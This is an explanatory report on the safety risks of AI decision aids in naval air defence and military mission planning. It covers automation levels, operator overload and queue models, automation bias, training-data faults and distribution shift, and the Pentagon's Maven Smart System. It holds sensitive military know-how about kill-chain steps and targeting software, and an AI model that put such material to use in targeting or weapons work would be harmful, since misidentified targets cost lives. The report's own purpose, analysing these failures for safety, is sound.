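# Safety Risks of AI Decision Aids for Tactical Decisions and Mission Planning

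## What are AI decision aids, and where do they enter military decisions?

An AI decision aid is software that gives a decision-maker information, or ranks or recommends options. Armed forces use these aids in two settings, which differ mostly in the time available. In a tactical decision, someone at a console has seconds or minutes during an engagement to decide whether to fire at an approaching object. In mission planning, a staff spends hours or days before an operation choosing its objectives, forces, routes, timing and weapons. The operator is whoever uses the aid, whether a watch officer on a ship or a planner at a headquarters.

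In both settings the person formally decides, but the software has already determined which objects appear on the screen, how they are labeled, and in what order. An error in any of these can lead the person to order a missile strike on the wrong aircraft.

### One air-defence engagement

An air-defence engagement has four functions: sensing, communicating, engaging, and assessing the result. For example, a warship's radar may detect an unknown object approaching the ship.

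In sensing, software first joins scattered radar returns into a track, a running record of one detected object's position, speed and assigned identity. An aid can add infrared images or the reply from the object's transponder (a radio that answers an electronic challenge) and then suggest what the object is, such as an airliner, a friendly fighter, a drone or a missile. The aid can produce a false alarm, where it labels a harmless object hostile, or a miss, where it fails to flag a hostile one.

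The track then has to reach other ships and the commander. Here an aid can match reports from several radars, so that one aircraft does not show up as two, and pick out the tracks that need the watch officer's attention. In the engage function, it ranks the tracks by threat, proposes a weapon and calculates when to fire. It then compares the track before and after the interception and advises whether to shoot again. If it wrongly reports a kill, the crew may stop watching a missile that is still approaching.

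*Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (Johnson, 2022), a set of slides from the US Naval Postgraduate School, divides the same sequence into many more steps. This "kill chain" runs from first detection through classifying, prioritising and validating the target to authorising a second attack. AI could enter at any step, so "the AI" in an engagement may well be several programs, each using the previous one's output.

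### One planning task

Suppose a staff has to bring a convoy of supply ships through a contested strait within four days. The planners first establish the constraints they cannot change, such as the deadline, the available escorts, the fuel, and the rules on the use of force. They estimate what the opponent has and might do. Then they draft a few courses of action, which are candidate plans detailed enough to compare. One might send the convoy through the northern channel tonight under air cover, and another might wait two days for minesweepers. The staff plays out each plan against the opponent's likely responses and compares the results, and the commander chooses a plan.

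Aids can help with all of this, often by doing routine work. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the American military, built planning tools during the 2026 war with Iran. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* describes one that summarised diplomatic cables affecting access to bases and airspace, and another that produced a picture of the previous day's movements in about 15 seconds, which used to take four to five hours of human work. Those figures come from the command's own data chief, and nobody outside the command has confirmed them. Neither tool chooses a plan, but if the summary leaves out a cable about a country closing its airspace, the staff may plan a route through that airspace.

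Planning also relies more than an engagement does on predicting how an opponent will behave. Planners can use physics to work out how far a ship can sail in a night, but not to predict whether the opponent will mine the northern channel. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that there are neither accurate models nor directly observed data for human interactions of this sort.

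### Levels of automation, and where the aid stops being an aid

The level of automation is how much of a decision the machine makes. Published scales have different numbers of steps, but five are enough for the warship.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Shows information | The display gives the track's speed, height and identity, and the officer does the rest. |
| Ranks | The software sorts forty tracks with the most threatening at the top. |
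| Recommends | It proposes a particular interceptor against the top track and a time to fire. |
| Acts on approval | It readies the interceptor and launches when the officer presses a key. |
| Acts unless stopped | It starts a ten-second countdown and launches unless the officer cancels. |

The first three are decision aids. The last is an autonomous weapon under US defence policy, which uses the term for any weapon that, once active, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override it. In Johnson's diagrams, a decision system's model sends its recommendation to a human, who commands the weapon, while an autonomous system's model sends the course of action directly to the hardware.

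Human approval is useful only if the human has time to think. If a missile flies at 300 metres per second and the radar first detects it at 15 kilometres, it arrives in 50 seconds. If the software needs 10 seconds to form and identify the track, and the interceptor must launch at least 15 seconds before impact, the officer has 25 seconds to check the identity, look for friendly aircraft and decide. If the missile flew twice as fast, the officer would have no time at all. A system that waits for approval would then either miss the chance to fire or receive approval from someone who has checked nothing. It would still be called a decision aid, but it would be hard to distinguish in practice from the bottom row of the table.

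### Written rules, learned models and language models

Many aids run on rules written by hand. A rule might label an object hostile if it is fast, is descending towards the ship and does not answer the transponder challenge. An engineer can read such a rule, question it, and trace a bad label to the line that produced it. But the rules cover only the situations that the people who wrote them thought of.

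Machine learning uses examples instead of written rules. Engineers collect examples such as many thousands of tracks whose true identity they know. The model is a large formula with many adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds it a track, compares its output with the known answer, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this until the outputs are accurate enough. In use, the model applies the same formula to a new track and returns something like "hostile, 0.93". No line in the formula gives the reason for that result. The formula also produces a number for any input, so a score of 0.93 doesn't guarantee that the training examples included anything like this track.

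Johnson's slides include a small example of the procedure from a 2021 student thesis by Daniel Edwards. A simulated ship uses a laser to defend itself against a swarm of drones, and can shoot either the nearest drone or the armed one first. The ship won 106 of 161 simulated engagements when it shot the nearest drone first, and 100 of 112 when it shot the armed one first. Edwards trained three standard learning algorithms to predict whether the ship would win under each tactic, so that the predictions could be used to recommend one. Over 69 engagements, they were right in 77 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the algorithm and the tactic. Each algorithm also predicted between one and five victories that turned out to be defeats, the error that would matter most to a captain. The example shows that such an aid offers a forecast with an error rate, but the samples are small and entirely simulated,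 so they provide little evidence about real drones.

The models discussed so far are classifiers, which pick from a fixed list of answers, such as hostile, friendly and unknown, or win and lose, and don't write justifications for them. Engineers can write down every possible output and count how often each is wrong. A language model learns from a large body of text to predict the next word or part of a word, and it produces a summary, an answer to a question or a draft plan by repeating this step. Engineers can't list all its possible outputs, and a draft plan often has no single right answer to count errors against. CSET warns that language models can present false information confidently, fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept a mistaken recommendation.

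### Hazard, failure mode, mishap, risk

Safety engineers keep apart several things that ordinary speech runs together. Picture a friendly fighter flying back to the ship with a dead transponder.

The failure mode is the specific way in which a part of the system goes wrong. Here, the classifier labels a fast, silent, approaching aircraft hostile. The hazard is the resulting condition, in which an officer with authority to fire sees a friendly aircraft labeled hostile. The mishap occurs if that aircraft is shot down. A hazard can last for hours without a mishap if the officer holds fire or the pilot calls in by voice. Risk combines how likely the mishap is with how bad it would be, so Johnson rates steps of the kill chain from one to five on both.

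For the likelihood, the example gives a simple product:

P(shoot-down) = P(wrong label) × P(officer fires, given the wrong label)

If the software labels one friendly track in 10,000 as hostile, and officers fire on one in ten of those, the ship will shoot down one friendly aircraft for every 100,000 friendly tracks. If officers fire on half of them, the same software leads to one in 20,000. The rate at which officers fire on mislabeled tracks is harder to estimate than the rate of mislabeling. How well officers identify aircraft unaided may not predict this rate, because an officer who has learned to rely on the label may check less. The silent transponder that produced the wrong label is also one of the first things a careful officer would check, so the officer and the software can easily make the same mistake.

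### The Maven Smart System

The most prominent aid in use in late 2026 is the Maven Smart System, which the US government owns and the software company Palantir develops. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a programme for labelling drone imagery. According to CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps then worked with technology companies to develop the present system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

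Maven takes in satellite imagery, drone video, radar, infrared, intercepted signals and location data from more than 150 sources, by Palantir's count. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that yellow boxes on the user's screen mark potential targets, blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, and a recommender proposes which weapons platform and munition to use on each target. This places Maven at the third level of the table. Palantir says the software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

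AI decision aids appeal to militaries because they promise speed. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes a CSET analysis that describes the older process as manual at every stage, from collecting data to matching munitions and granting permission. According to the analysis, the goal is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. Tom's Hardware relays a claim that about 20 people with Maven matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war. If 20 people split 1,000 decisions an hour evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision, with no pauses. This gives an idea of how brief each human approval would have to be at that pace, though neither figure measures how long anyone looked at a target.

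Maven contains both kinds of learned model. The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of the project, says in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that it uses computer vision, which finds objects in images, and large language models. Early in 2026 the language model was Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon then fell out with Anthropic over the company's contract restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, was saying that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago", and that users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. In October Palantir's technology chief listed models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, according to Clubic's *Palantir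 affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Both men have an interest in saying the change went smoothly. Operators now use the same platform with a different model, which may make different mistakes.

The number of Maven users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, according to a senior Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Some 5,500 people in the Marine Corps used Maven in a single month that summer, and the Corps opened it to all its commands and reserves under an agreement of 1 October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). NATO acquired its own version in March 2025. In a March 2026 memo, the Pentagon ordered that Maven become a "program of record", with stable long-term funding, by the end of September.

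The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Transportation Command's planning tools also run inside it. Combining these tools spares people from copying data between programs, which can introduce errors, but it also means that a wrong label or an outdated data feed can reach the planner, the targeting cell and the commander at once. With separate systems, conflicting results might have made someone suspicious.

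### The question as the Navy's school put it

The Naval Postgraduate School studied the safety of AI decision aids from October 2020 to October 2021, finishing about a year before ChatGPT appeared. The weapons division of the Naval Air Warfare Center sponsored the project. *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that threats growing in number, speed, diversity and lethality can overwhelm human decision-making, and that the Navy wanted AI to help. It examines what safety risks come with AI aids for tactical decisions and mission planning, whether such aids can support safety analysis in a way that draws on the cognitive strengths of both people and machines, and what concepts, requirements and methods would make deployment safe.

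They gave three reasons for concern. One is that learning systems are, in their words, "non-deterministic, complex, and adaptive" and prone to unintended behaviour. The description fits some systems better than others. A trained classifier with fixed parameters will normally give the same answer to the same input, but its answer to an untested input is hard to predict. A language model's answers to the same input often vary in wording, and sometimes in substance. A system that kept learning in the field, which the study mentions as a future possibility, would drift from the version its engineers had tested.

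The next reason is that war is a poor source of suitable data. A learned model needs data for training, evaluation and operation, and these must represent the situation in which the aid will work and be free of bias and tampering. CSET describes the same problem from the commander's perspective, noting that combat data are limited and that opponents try to falsify them.

The remaining reason is human-machine teaming. Operators need an appropriate degree of trust in the aid, and someone has to set how much of each decision is automated. Johnson and colleagues would vary that level with the situation. People would weigh the options when time allows, but engagement decisions may have to be more automated when there is very little time.

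The team drew these reasons from literature, workshops, talks with experts and the analysis of invented scenarios. These methods are sound for finding where aids might fail, but they cannot measure how often they do. The proposal for an adjustable level of automation also has a weakness, because the attacks that force a ship into its more automated mode will be unusually fast, crowded or strange, and engineers had the fewest training examples for such attacks.

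## How do more, faster and more varied threats overload operators?

More threats bring more decisions, faster threats leave less time for each decision, and more varied threats make each decision take longer. Any of these can cause overload, the state in which decisions arrive faster than operators can make them properly. Lethality, which Johnson and colleagues also listed, makes the consequences of a mistake worse but doesn't by itself give the operator more to do.

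The causes call for different remedies. A second officer can take half the tracks in a crowded attack, but is little help against a single missile that arrives before the first officer has decided what to do.

### More decisions, less time, longer work

More threats mean more tracks waiting for a decision. An officer who needs 30 seconds to decide what a track is and what to do about it can handle two a minute. If three arrive every minute, the backlog grows by one a minute and reaches ten after ten minutes. Delays start well before arrivals exceed two a minute, because tracks arrive at uneven intervals and two can appear together, leaving one to wait.

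Faster threats leave less time for every step of the defence. Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, modelled an air-defence engagement as 17 decision points and 19 supporting functions, such as sensing and communication. They took three threats from open sources, which allowed 58.65, 9.72 and 1.51 minutes for the engagement. Against the slowest, people could make every decision and the simulated defence always succeeded. Against the middle one, the team assigned much of the work to software, and 1,000 simulated engagements took 8.08 minutes on average. That average is within the 9.72 minutes available, but it doesn't show how many engagements overran.

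The fastest threat left about five seconds (0.09 minutes) for each decision point. The defence then succeeded only if software cut the time taken by more than 97 per cent, and the team had set the system to make every decision without a person. These results depend on times that the team assigned to each step, and the team left measuring real human decision times to later work. It also simulated one threat at a time, so the five-second figure applies only when the officer has no other track to deal with.

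More varied threats affect the decisions operators have to make. Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, interviewed 31 experienced people who worked with Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system. The interviews covered 14 real incidents containing 183 decisions, of which 103 were assessments of the situation, such as judging what an unknown aircraft was or what it was about to do. The crews made all of these assessments either by matching what they saw to a familiar pattern or by building a story to explain it. Choosing a response took much less deliberation. In these decisions, 95 per cent of the options came from recognising a familiar situation, and the crews compared several options only 5 per cent of the time.

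The counts measure how often each decision came up in incidents that people remembered, and the most frequent decisions may not be the hardest. Still, they suggest that an aid that only ranks responses would not help with most of the work.

Matching is generally quicker than building a story, so unfamiliar objects take up more of the officer's time. Suppose, for illustration, that a match takes 20 seconds and a story takes 100. If one track in eight needs a story, the average is 30 seconds and the officer settles two tracks a minute. One in eight is plausible, since Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, attributed 12 per cent of Aegis commanders' information exchanges about the situation to story-building. If the opponent then mixes in decoys, drones and aircraft on odd flight paths, so that one track in four needs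 a story, the average rises to 40 seconds and the officer settles only 1.5 tracks a minute, even though tracks are arriving no faster than before.

Operators often face these causes of overload at the same time, and an opponent who wants to overwhelm a ship has good reason to combine them. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions* (Burns, Collier and colleagues, 2021) describes weapons decisions as involving unexpected threats that are hard to identify, with less time to react.

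### A queue at one console

A simple queue model shows how quickly these pressures cause late decisions. It assumes that an average of 1 track arrives each minute, that one operator can clear an average of 2 tracks a minute, and that the operator must clear each track within 90 seconds of its arrival.

In the simplest queue, arrivals are random, so a track is as likely to appear in one second as in any other. Handling times follow an exponential distribution, which means that most tracks take little time and a few take very long. Let μ be the clearance rate, λ the arrival rate and t the time limit. The chance that a track takes longer than t, counting both the wait and the handling, is

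P(late) = exp(−(μ − λ) × t)

The formula depends on how many tracks are already in the queue when a new one arrives. The operator is busy for a share λ/μ of the time, and a queue with one more track is less likely by that same factor. The new track waits for the operator to handle all the tracks ahead of it, and then for its own handling. Summing over every possible queue length, weighted by its probability, gives the expression above.

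With the starting figures, the share of late tracks is exp(−1.5), or 22 per cent. Tracks are late even though the operator is idle half the time, because they sometimes arrive close together and some take a long time to settle.

| Case | Arrivals per minute | Cleared per minute | Time limit | Operator busy | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 90 s | 50% | 22% |
| More threats | 1.8 | 2 | 90 s | 90% | 74% |
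| Faster threats | 1 | 2 | 30 s | 50% | 61% |
| More varied threats | 1 | 1.5 | 90 s | 67% | 47% |

The average time from a track's arrival to its settlement is 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the rate at which the operator can settle tracks and λ is the rate at which they arrive. The gap between the two rates is the operator's spare capacity. If the operator can settle two tracks a minute, raising arrivals from 1 to 1.8 a minute cuts that capacity to a fifth and raises the average time from one minute to five.

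The row for faster threats is unusual because the operator is still idle half the time but is late on most tracks. Even without a queue, 37 per cent of tracks would miss the 30-second limit because handling alone takes too long. More operators could shorten the queue but would not reduce that 37 per cent. A commander who judged the crew's load by how busy everyone looked would not notice the delays.

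Small changes also compound. Lateness rises from 22 per cent to between 35 and 37 per cent if arrivals rise to 1.3 a minute, clearance falls to 1.7 a minute, or the time limit falls to one minute. If all three changes happen together, it rises to 67 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to a planning staff, over hours instead of seconds. Suppose the convoy planners need an average of six hours to rework their plan after an important change, and such a change comes every eight hours on average. They can handle changes faster than changes arrive, but the average time from a change to a plan that accounts for it is 24 hours, a quarter of the four days they have. An aid that halved the reworking time would cut this to under five hours, provided it didn't also give the staff many new changes to consider.

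### Where real crews differ from the model

The model assumes a single operator who takes tracks in order of arrival, never abandons or returns to one, and works at the same pace under any load. It also assumes the queue has run long enough to settle into its typical pattern. Real crews break all of these assumptions, sometimes to their advantage.

Several people share the work on a warship, and they deal with the most dangerous tracks first, which protects the urgent decisions as long as the ranking is right. A raid may also last only a few minutes. A crew that starts with no tracks waiting won't immediately have the backlog on which the 74 per cent figure is based, so the model overstates lateness in a short raid where tracks arrive at random but at a steady average rate.

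Attackers, however, choose when to fire. If eight missiles appear at the same moment, an operator who can assess two a minute will have decided on about three of them after 90 seconds, and on the last after about four minutes. Someone must also keep watching the tracks that have already been assessed, because an aircraft that the officer judged harmless can turn towards the ship.

Switching between tracks also slows the operator. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell argue that predictions of how many vehicles one person can control must account for waiting times, including the time a person needs to reorient after switching. Suppose each switch adds five seconds to the 30 that a track takes. The operator then clears about 1.7 tracks a minute, fewer than the 1.8 that arrive in the crowded case, so the queue grows for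 as long as the attack lasts.

People can also work faster when the queue grows, usually by checking less. This would improve the model's figures, which include late decisions but not wrong ones. The percentages therefore don't predict how any actual ship would perform, and a crew that is never late may still be overloaded.

### An aid changes both rates

If the operator in the crowded case has an aid that gathers the data on each track, and can therefore clear 3 tracks a minute instead of 2, the share of tracks cleared late falls from 74 to 17 per cent.

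If the aid also raises its own alerts, many of them about birds or duplicate tracks, so that 2.6 items a minute need attention instead of 1.8, lateness goes back up to 55 per cent. The operator is still better off than with no aid, but has lost most of the benefit. At 2.8 items a minute the benefit would be gone, because the extra alerts would match the one extra track a minute that the aid lets the operator clear.

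This limits how cautious a designer can make the aid. With a lower alert threshold, the aid flags more doubtful objects, so it misses fewer threats but raises more false alarms. Each false alarm delays whatever is behind it in the queue, which may be a real missile that the aid labeled correctly. A test that presents one track at a time can't detect this delay because no other track is waiting.

In at least one experiment, an aid meant to relieve overload made performance worse. Operators supervised simulated unmanned aircraft that had to destroy a set of targets within a limited time, using one of four levels of automated support. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, operators performed worst with the version that predicted when they would be overloaded and suggested ways to reduce the load. A likely reason is that they had to manage the forecast as well as the aircraft. The most automated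 version, which went ahead unless the operator objected, did best on several measures, but it also caused aircraft to destroy friendly targets more often.

### How many objects can one person supervise?

Researchers who work on robots and unmanned aircraft usually describe this limit by fan-out, the most machines that one person can supervise. Suppose each vehicle can run alone for four minutes and then needs one minute of attention. While the first runs alone, the operator can attend to four others, so the fan-out is five. If the operator needs an extra minute each time to recall what the vehicle was doing, they can attend to only two others, and the fan-out drops to three.

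In one experiment, 42 US Navy personnel used a two-screen simulation to redirect missiles in flight to urgent new targets while also handling secondary tasks. They controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, their performance on three objective measures and their awareness of the situation fell significantly. The researchers noted a similar decline among air traffic controllers, who do worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11. They proposed, as a general warning sign, that performance suffers markedly once a person is busy 70 per cent of the time.

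In the queue model, lateness rises smoothly as the operator gets busier, with no jump at 70 per cent. With a clearance rate of 2 tracks a minute and a 90-second limit, the share of late tracks rises from 22 to 74 per cent, and is 41 per cent when the operator is busy 70 per cent of the time. If people do have a threshold near that point, it reflects something the model omits, perhaps the spare moments in which an operator takes in the whole picture. The threshold would also give no warning about faster threats, which made the operator late on most tracks while busy only half the time.

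A more recent experiment, reported in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), tested monitoring alone, without intervention. In a simulated suburb, 24 people each monitored between three and nine automated vehicles. They only had to spot vehicles that might need help and pass them to another operator. They did best with five to seven vehicles and could manage nine for a short time. Earlier estimates ranged from 2 to 12 vehicles, and the researchers attribute this range largely to experiments that combined monitoring with intervening.

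None of these numbers should go straight into a warship's staffing plan, because a track that might be hostile demands more thought than a missile in flight or a car. Missiles follow their last instructions until someone changes them, and nobody was trying to deceive the people watching the cars. The Coventry result is still useful in showing that the number of objects a person can handle depends heavily on whether someone else takes over the ones that need work.

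A fixed limit also doesn't account for how load varies from minute to minute. *Dynamic Operator Overload* presents a model that predicts a supervisor's failures in real time from changes in time constraints and in where the supervisor looks. It measures overload by the damage that simulated unmanned aircraft suffered in hazardous areas. Unlike a count of objects, eye movements can show that an operator hasn't looked at one of the aircraft for some time.

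### What operators drop first

The Navy started a research programme after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In that programme, Morrison and colleagues examined how experienced teams coped with crowded, ambiguous scenarios near a coast, and then built a display to help Aegis crews.

The teams forgot or mixed up details. Officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, or remembered an aircraft as descending when it was climbing. They also associated past events and their own ship's actions with the wrong track. Mistakes like these can change a decision. If the ship warned one aircraft but an officer remembers it warning another, the officer may treat the second aircraft's silence as hostile.

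The teams also stopped revising their judgements. Some kept their first assessment of a threat throughout the scenario, despite new information. Others judged a track by old intelligence or by what a similar track had done, or became fixed on a single task. Cummings saw this kind of fixation in simulations of a control station for Tomahawk cruise missiles. The operators' main task was to monitor missiles in flight and redirect them as needed, but some became absorbed in chat messages and neglected the missiles. A missile that needs a new target may be harder to notice than a chat message that needs an answer, because it may look much like the others on the map.

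These observations fit a pattern in which people under load keep doing the work in front of them and drop work that nobody prompts them to do, such as scanning the quiet tracks or questioning an early label, though they don't establish a strict order. Overload is therefore hard to see from outside, because the crew is still talking and pressing buttons.

Morrison and colleagues designed their display to counter these losses. It drew each track's height and distance over time, so nobody had to remember whether an aircraft was climbing. It also listed tracks by priority and showed the evidence for and against each track's current assessment. The team deliberately left as much of the decision as possible to the officers.

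Eight expert teams then ran two simulated scenarios with the display and two without it. Early and midway through the scenarios, teams using the display identified significantly more of the tracks that five independent experts had chosen as critical. The difference disappeared late in the scenarios, possibly because the dangerous tracks had become obvious. With the display, teams were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, and they devoted less of their conversation to passing sensor data to one another.

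This evidence is encouraging but modest, because the researchers were testing their own design with a small number of teams and couldn't tell which parts of the display had helped. Observers who checked once a minute found the officers attending to the display in 66 per cent of checks. In that version the map was on a separate screen, so officers had to look away from it to use the aid. Still, the result shows that an aid can reduce the load by leaving people less to remember and discuss, without telling them what to do.

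### From deciding to checking

When an aid recommends an answer, the officer's job changes from identifying a track to judging whether the software has identified it correctly. This saves time only if judging is quicker.

The aid in the queue example raised clearance from 2 to 3 tracks a minute, cutting the average time per track from 30 seconds to 20. The aid may save ten seconds of real work on each track by collecting data that the officer used to look up. Or a proper check may still take 30 seconds, and the officer may be accepting 40 per cent of the recommendations unread, at 5 seconds each. Both would produce the same average, so to find out which is happening, a tester has to make the aid give some wrong recommendations and see whether the officer catches them.

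Time pressure encourages people to rely on the software. In a simulation of missile-strike planning, planners used the automation significantly more often when time was short, although the researchers found no significant change in how the planners approached the problem.

Commanders may also use the time an aid saves to give each operator more work. Suppose an operator with an aid handles 2.5 tracks a minute, a load nobody would have given one person before the aid arrived. If the aid fails and the operator can again clear only 2 a minute, the backlog grows by one track every two minutes. In practice it would grow faster at first, because the operator would have to rebuild the picture of the situation that the software had been maintaining.

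On most watches there is no raid, and the operator has too little to do. It is then hard to keep paying attention to a display on which something important rarely happens. Suppose the aid mislabels one track in 1,000 and the operator reviews 30 tracks an hour. A wrong label appears about once in 33 hours, or roughly once in four eight-hour watches. An operator who checks every label will usually get the same results for days as one who checks none. Checking brings no visible reward, and this is one way that automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other evidence, can develop.

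The US Army faced this problem with Patriot, its highly automated air-defence missile system. After Patriot units shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, the engineering psychologist Hawley (2017) led the Army's internal effort to make the operators more vigilant. Crews can't solve the problem just by trying harder to concentrate, because the task gives them so little to focus on.

Underload can also lead people to intervene when they shouldn't. With only three vehicles to watch, the supervisors in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* tended to micro-manage, often misjudging which situations needed a person and handing over control unnecessarily. With a car, this causes a short delay. An air-defence officer with only one ambiguous track to watch might read too much into small changes of course, though an experiment on suburban traffic can't establish that.

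If the Navy sizes a crew for ordinary watches, that crew will depend on its decision aid during a forty-track raid. A crew large enough for the raid will have little to do on nearly every other watch.

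## Why does an aid misjudge the situation in front of it?

An aid can mislabel a track because of the examples engineers collected years before an engagement, or because of a faulty radar return a second before it. Johnson sorts the root causes of AI failures in roughly this way, into those that arise while engineers design, train and test a system and those that arise once it is in use. Most causes in the first group involve data. A crew at sea can't correct them and usually can't detect them, because the screen shows "hostile" whether the training data held ten thousand similar tracks or none.

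Johnson and colleagues include biased and uncertain predictions among their failure modes. A biased aid errs in a consistent direction, for example by labelling slow aircraft harmless whatever else they do, and a crew might learn to allow for that. Uncertain predictions are harder to allow for, since a slight change in a radar reading can flip a track from harmless to hostile and back.

### Faults in the training examples

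Training adjusts a classifier to use whatever separates the hostile examples from the harmless ones. Suppose all the hostile examples come from a test range, where one type of radar recorded drones simulating missiles, and all the harmless ones come from patrols that used another type. Training can then reduce the classifier's error by making it respond to the difference between the radars. Such a classifier will do well on new recordings from the same two places but badly on a real missile.

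In *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) call such features "meaningless patterns" and rate them a high risk to a ship defending itself. The rating is the judgement of five master's students at the Naval Postgraduate School, and it is partly circular. They rated the fault as fairly likely because the system lacked the right data in the scenario they had written.

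A model with enough adjustable numbers can also fit coincidences in its data, such as the exact heights at which a dozen recorded missiles happened to fly. It then makes few errors on those examples and many more on new ones, which engineers call overfitting. Conversely, a model underfits when it is too simple to fit even the examples it has. For example, a formula that uses only speed can't distinguish a fast airliner from a slow missile, however many examples of each engineers collect.

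Labels can also mislead an aid, because often nobody knows what a track was. If an enemy aircraft approaches with missiles under its wings and then turns back, the recording shows no attack, and whoever labels it may well write "harmless". That label accurately describes what the aircraft did that day, but the officer needs to know what a similar aircraft might do.

When hostile tracks are rare, even a few labelling errors can outnumber them. If one track in 1,000 is hostile and labellers wrongly mark 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones as hostile, a set of 1,000 tracks will contain about six labelled hostile, five of them harmless.

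Collecting more examples of hostile equipment could help, but they are hard to get. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* points out that developers of driverless cars can photograph pedestrians and streetlights from every side, while pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are scarce. Developers increasingly fill the gap with synthetic data, images that software generates from real ones. This provides more examples but may not add variation that nobody thought to simulate.

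### The wrong objective

A model trained on good data can still learn the wrong thing, because training reduces only the measure of error that engineers choose, called the cost function. Johnson lists an error in the cost function as a root cause.

The simplest measure is the number of wrong labels. If one track in 1,000 is hostile, a model that labels every track harmless is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but it never warns of an attack. An aid that correctly labels 99 per cent of hostile tracks and 99 per cent of harmless ones is right 99 per cent of the time, so it scores worse by this measure.

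Engineers can correct for this by giving misses more weight. If one miss counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, the model that never warns has a penalty of 1,000 over those 1,000 tracks, and the 99 per cent aid has a penalty of about 20. But the weight of 1,000 is a judgement about how many false alarms are as bad as one missed missile. A naval commander should make that judgement, but an engineer may make it instead while adjusting a training program.

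The scores that researchers use to compare finished models can be misleading in a similar way. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines software that finds small, distant objects in infrared images. A standard false-alarm score divides the area of the false detections by the area of the images, so it can understate small ones. If every image were 256 pixels square and contained one false target of nine pixels, those targets would add only about 0.014 percentage points to the score, but an operator would see a false contact in every image.

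Two aids can also disagree because they have different jobs. Cruz and colleagues imagine an airfield under attack from bombers and the cruise missiles they have launched. The aid at the higher command recommends attacking the bombers, while the local aid recommends stopping the missiles. Each recommendation may be reasonable for the area that aid is meant to protect. The danger in the scenario is that there is no procedure for settling the disagreement while the missiles are in the air.

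### Sensor errors and old records

A sound model will still give a wrong answer if its input is wrong. If an airliner and a fighter cross on the radar screen, the tracking software may swap them. The airliner's track would then carry the fighter's history, which might include a steep dive and a failure to answer a radio warning. The classifier would label the airliner hostile, although that label would be correct for the fighter.

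Missing data can cause similar errors. An aircraft that doesn't answer a transponder challenge is suspicious. If the software also records "no reply" for aircraft that were never challenged, a fault in the ship's own equipment will make every aircraft nearby look more hostile. Cruz and colleagues also describe other sensing problems, including lost tracks, conflicting detections when many threats arrive together, and too little data to calculate a path.

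These errors accumulate along the chain of programs. If four programs in a row are each right 98 per cent of the time, and none can correct an earlier mistake, the final output is right about 92 per cent of the time.

In planning, the faulty input may be an old record. After an American missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, Air Force Times and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* pointed to outdated target data or ageing databases. Even a classifier trained on perfect examples would not have helped if the record still listed the site as military.

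### When the world differs from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications (2025)* describes two forms. In covariate shift, the categories stay the same but their appearance changes, as when a camera that viewed missile launchers from the side now views them from above. In semantic shift, the categories themselves change, usually because something new appears, such as a type of drone that did not exist when engineers collected the training data.

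A classifier that can output only "airliner", "fighter" or "missile" has to give a new type of drone one of those labels. Adding an "unknown" label helps only partly, because the model learns that label from examples too and may not apply it to an object unlike any of them. According to the review, a model can't detect that an input is far from its training data unless engineers add a specific mechanism for doing so.

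In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described a US Air Force test that involved covariate shift. Engineers had trained an experimental program on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. They then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". His account is a spoken summary without published data, and because the angle and the number of missiles changed together, it doesn't show how much each change contributed to the errors.

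A change in viewing angle can make an aid misjudge a radar image. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture of the ground from the echoes it collects as it moves, and vehicles cast shadows in the picture where the beam can't reach. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data (2025)*, which tests classifiers trained on simulated radar images against measured ones, notes that these shadows get shorter when the radar points down more steeply. A model that has learned to recognise a tank partly by its shadow then receives a different pattern from the same tank.

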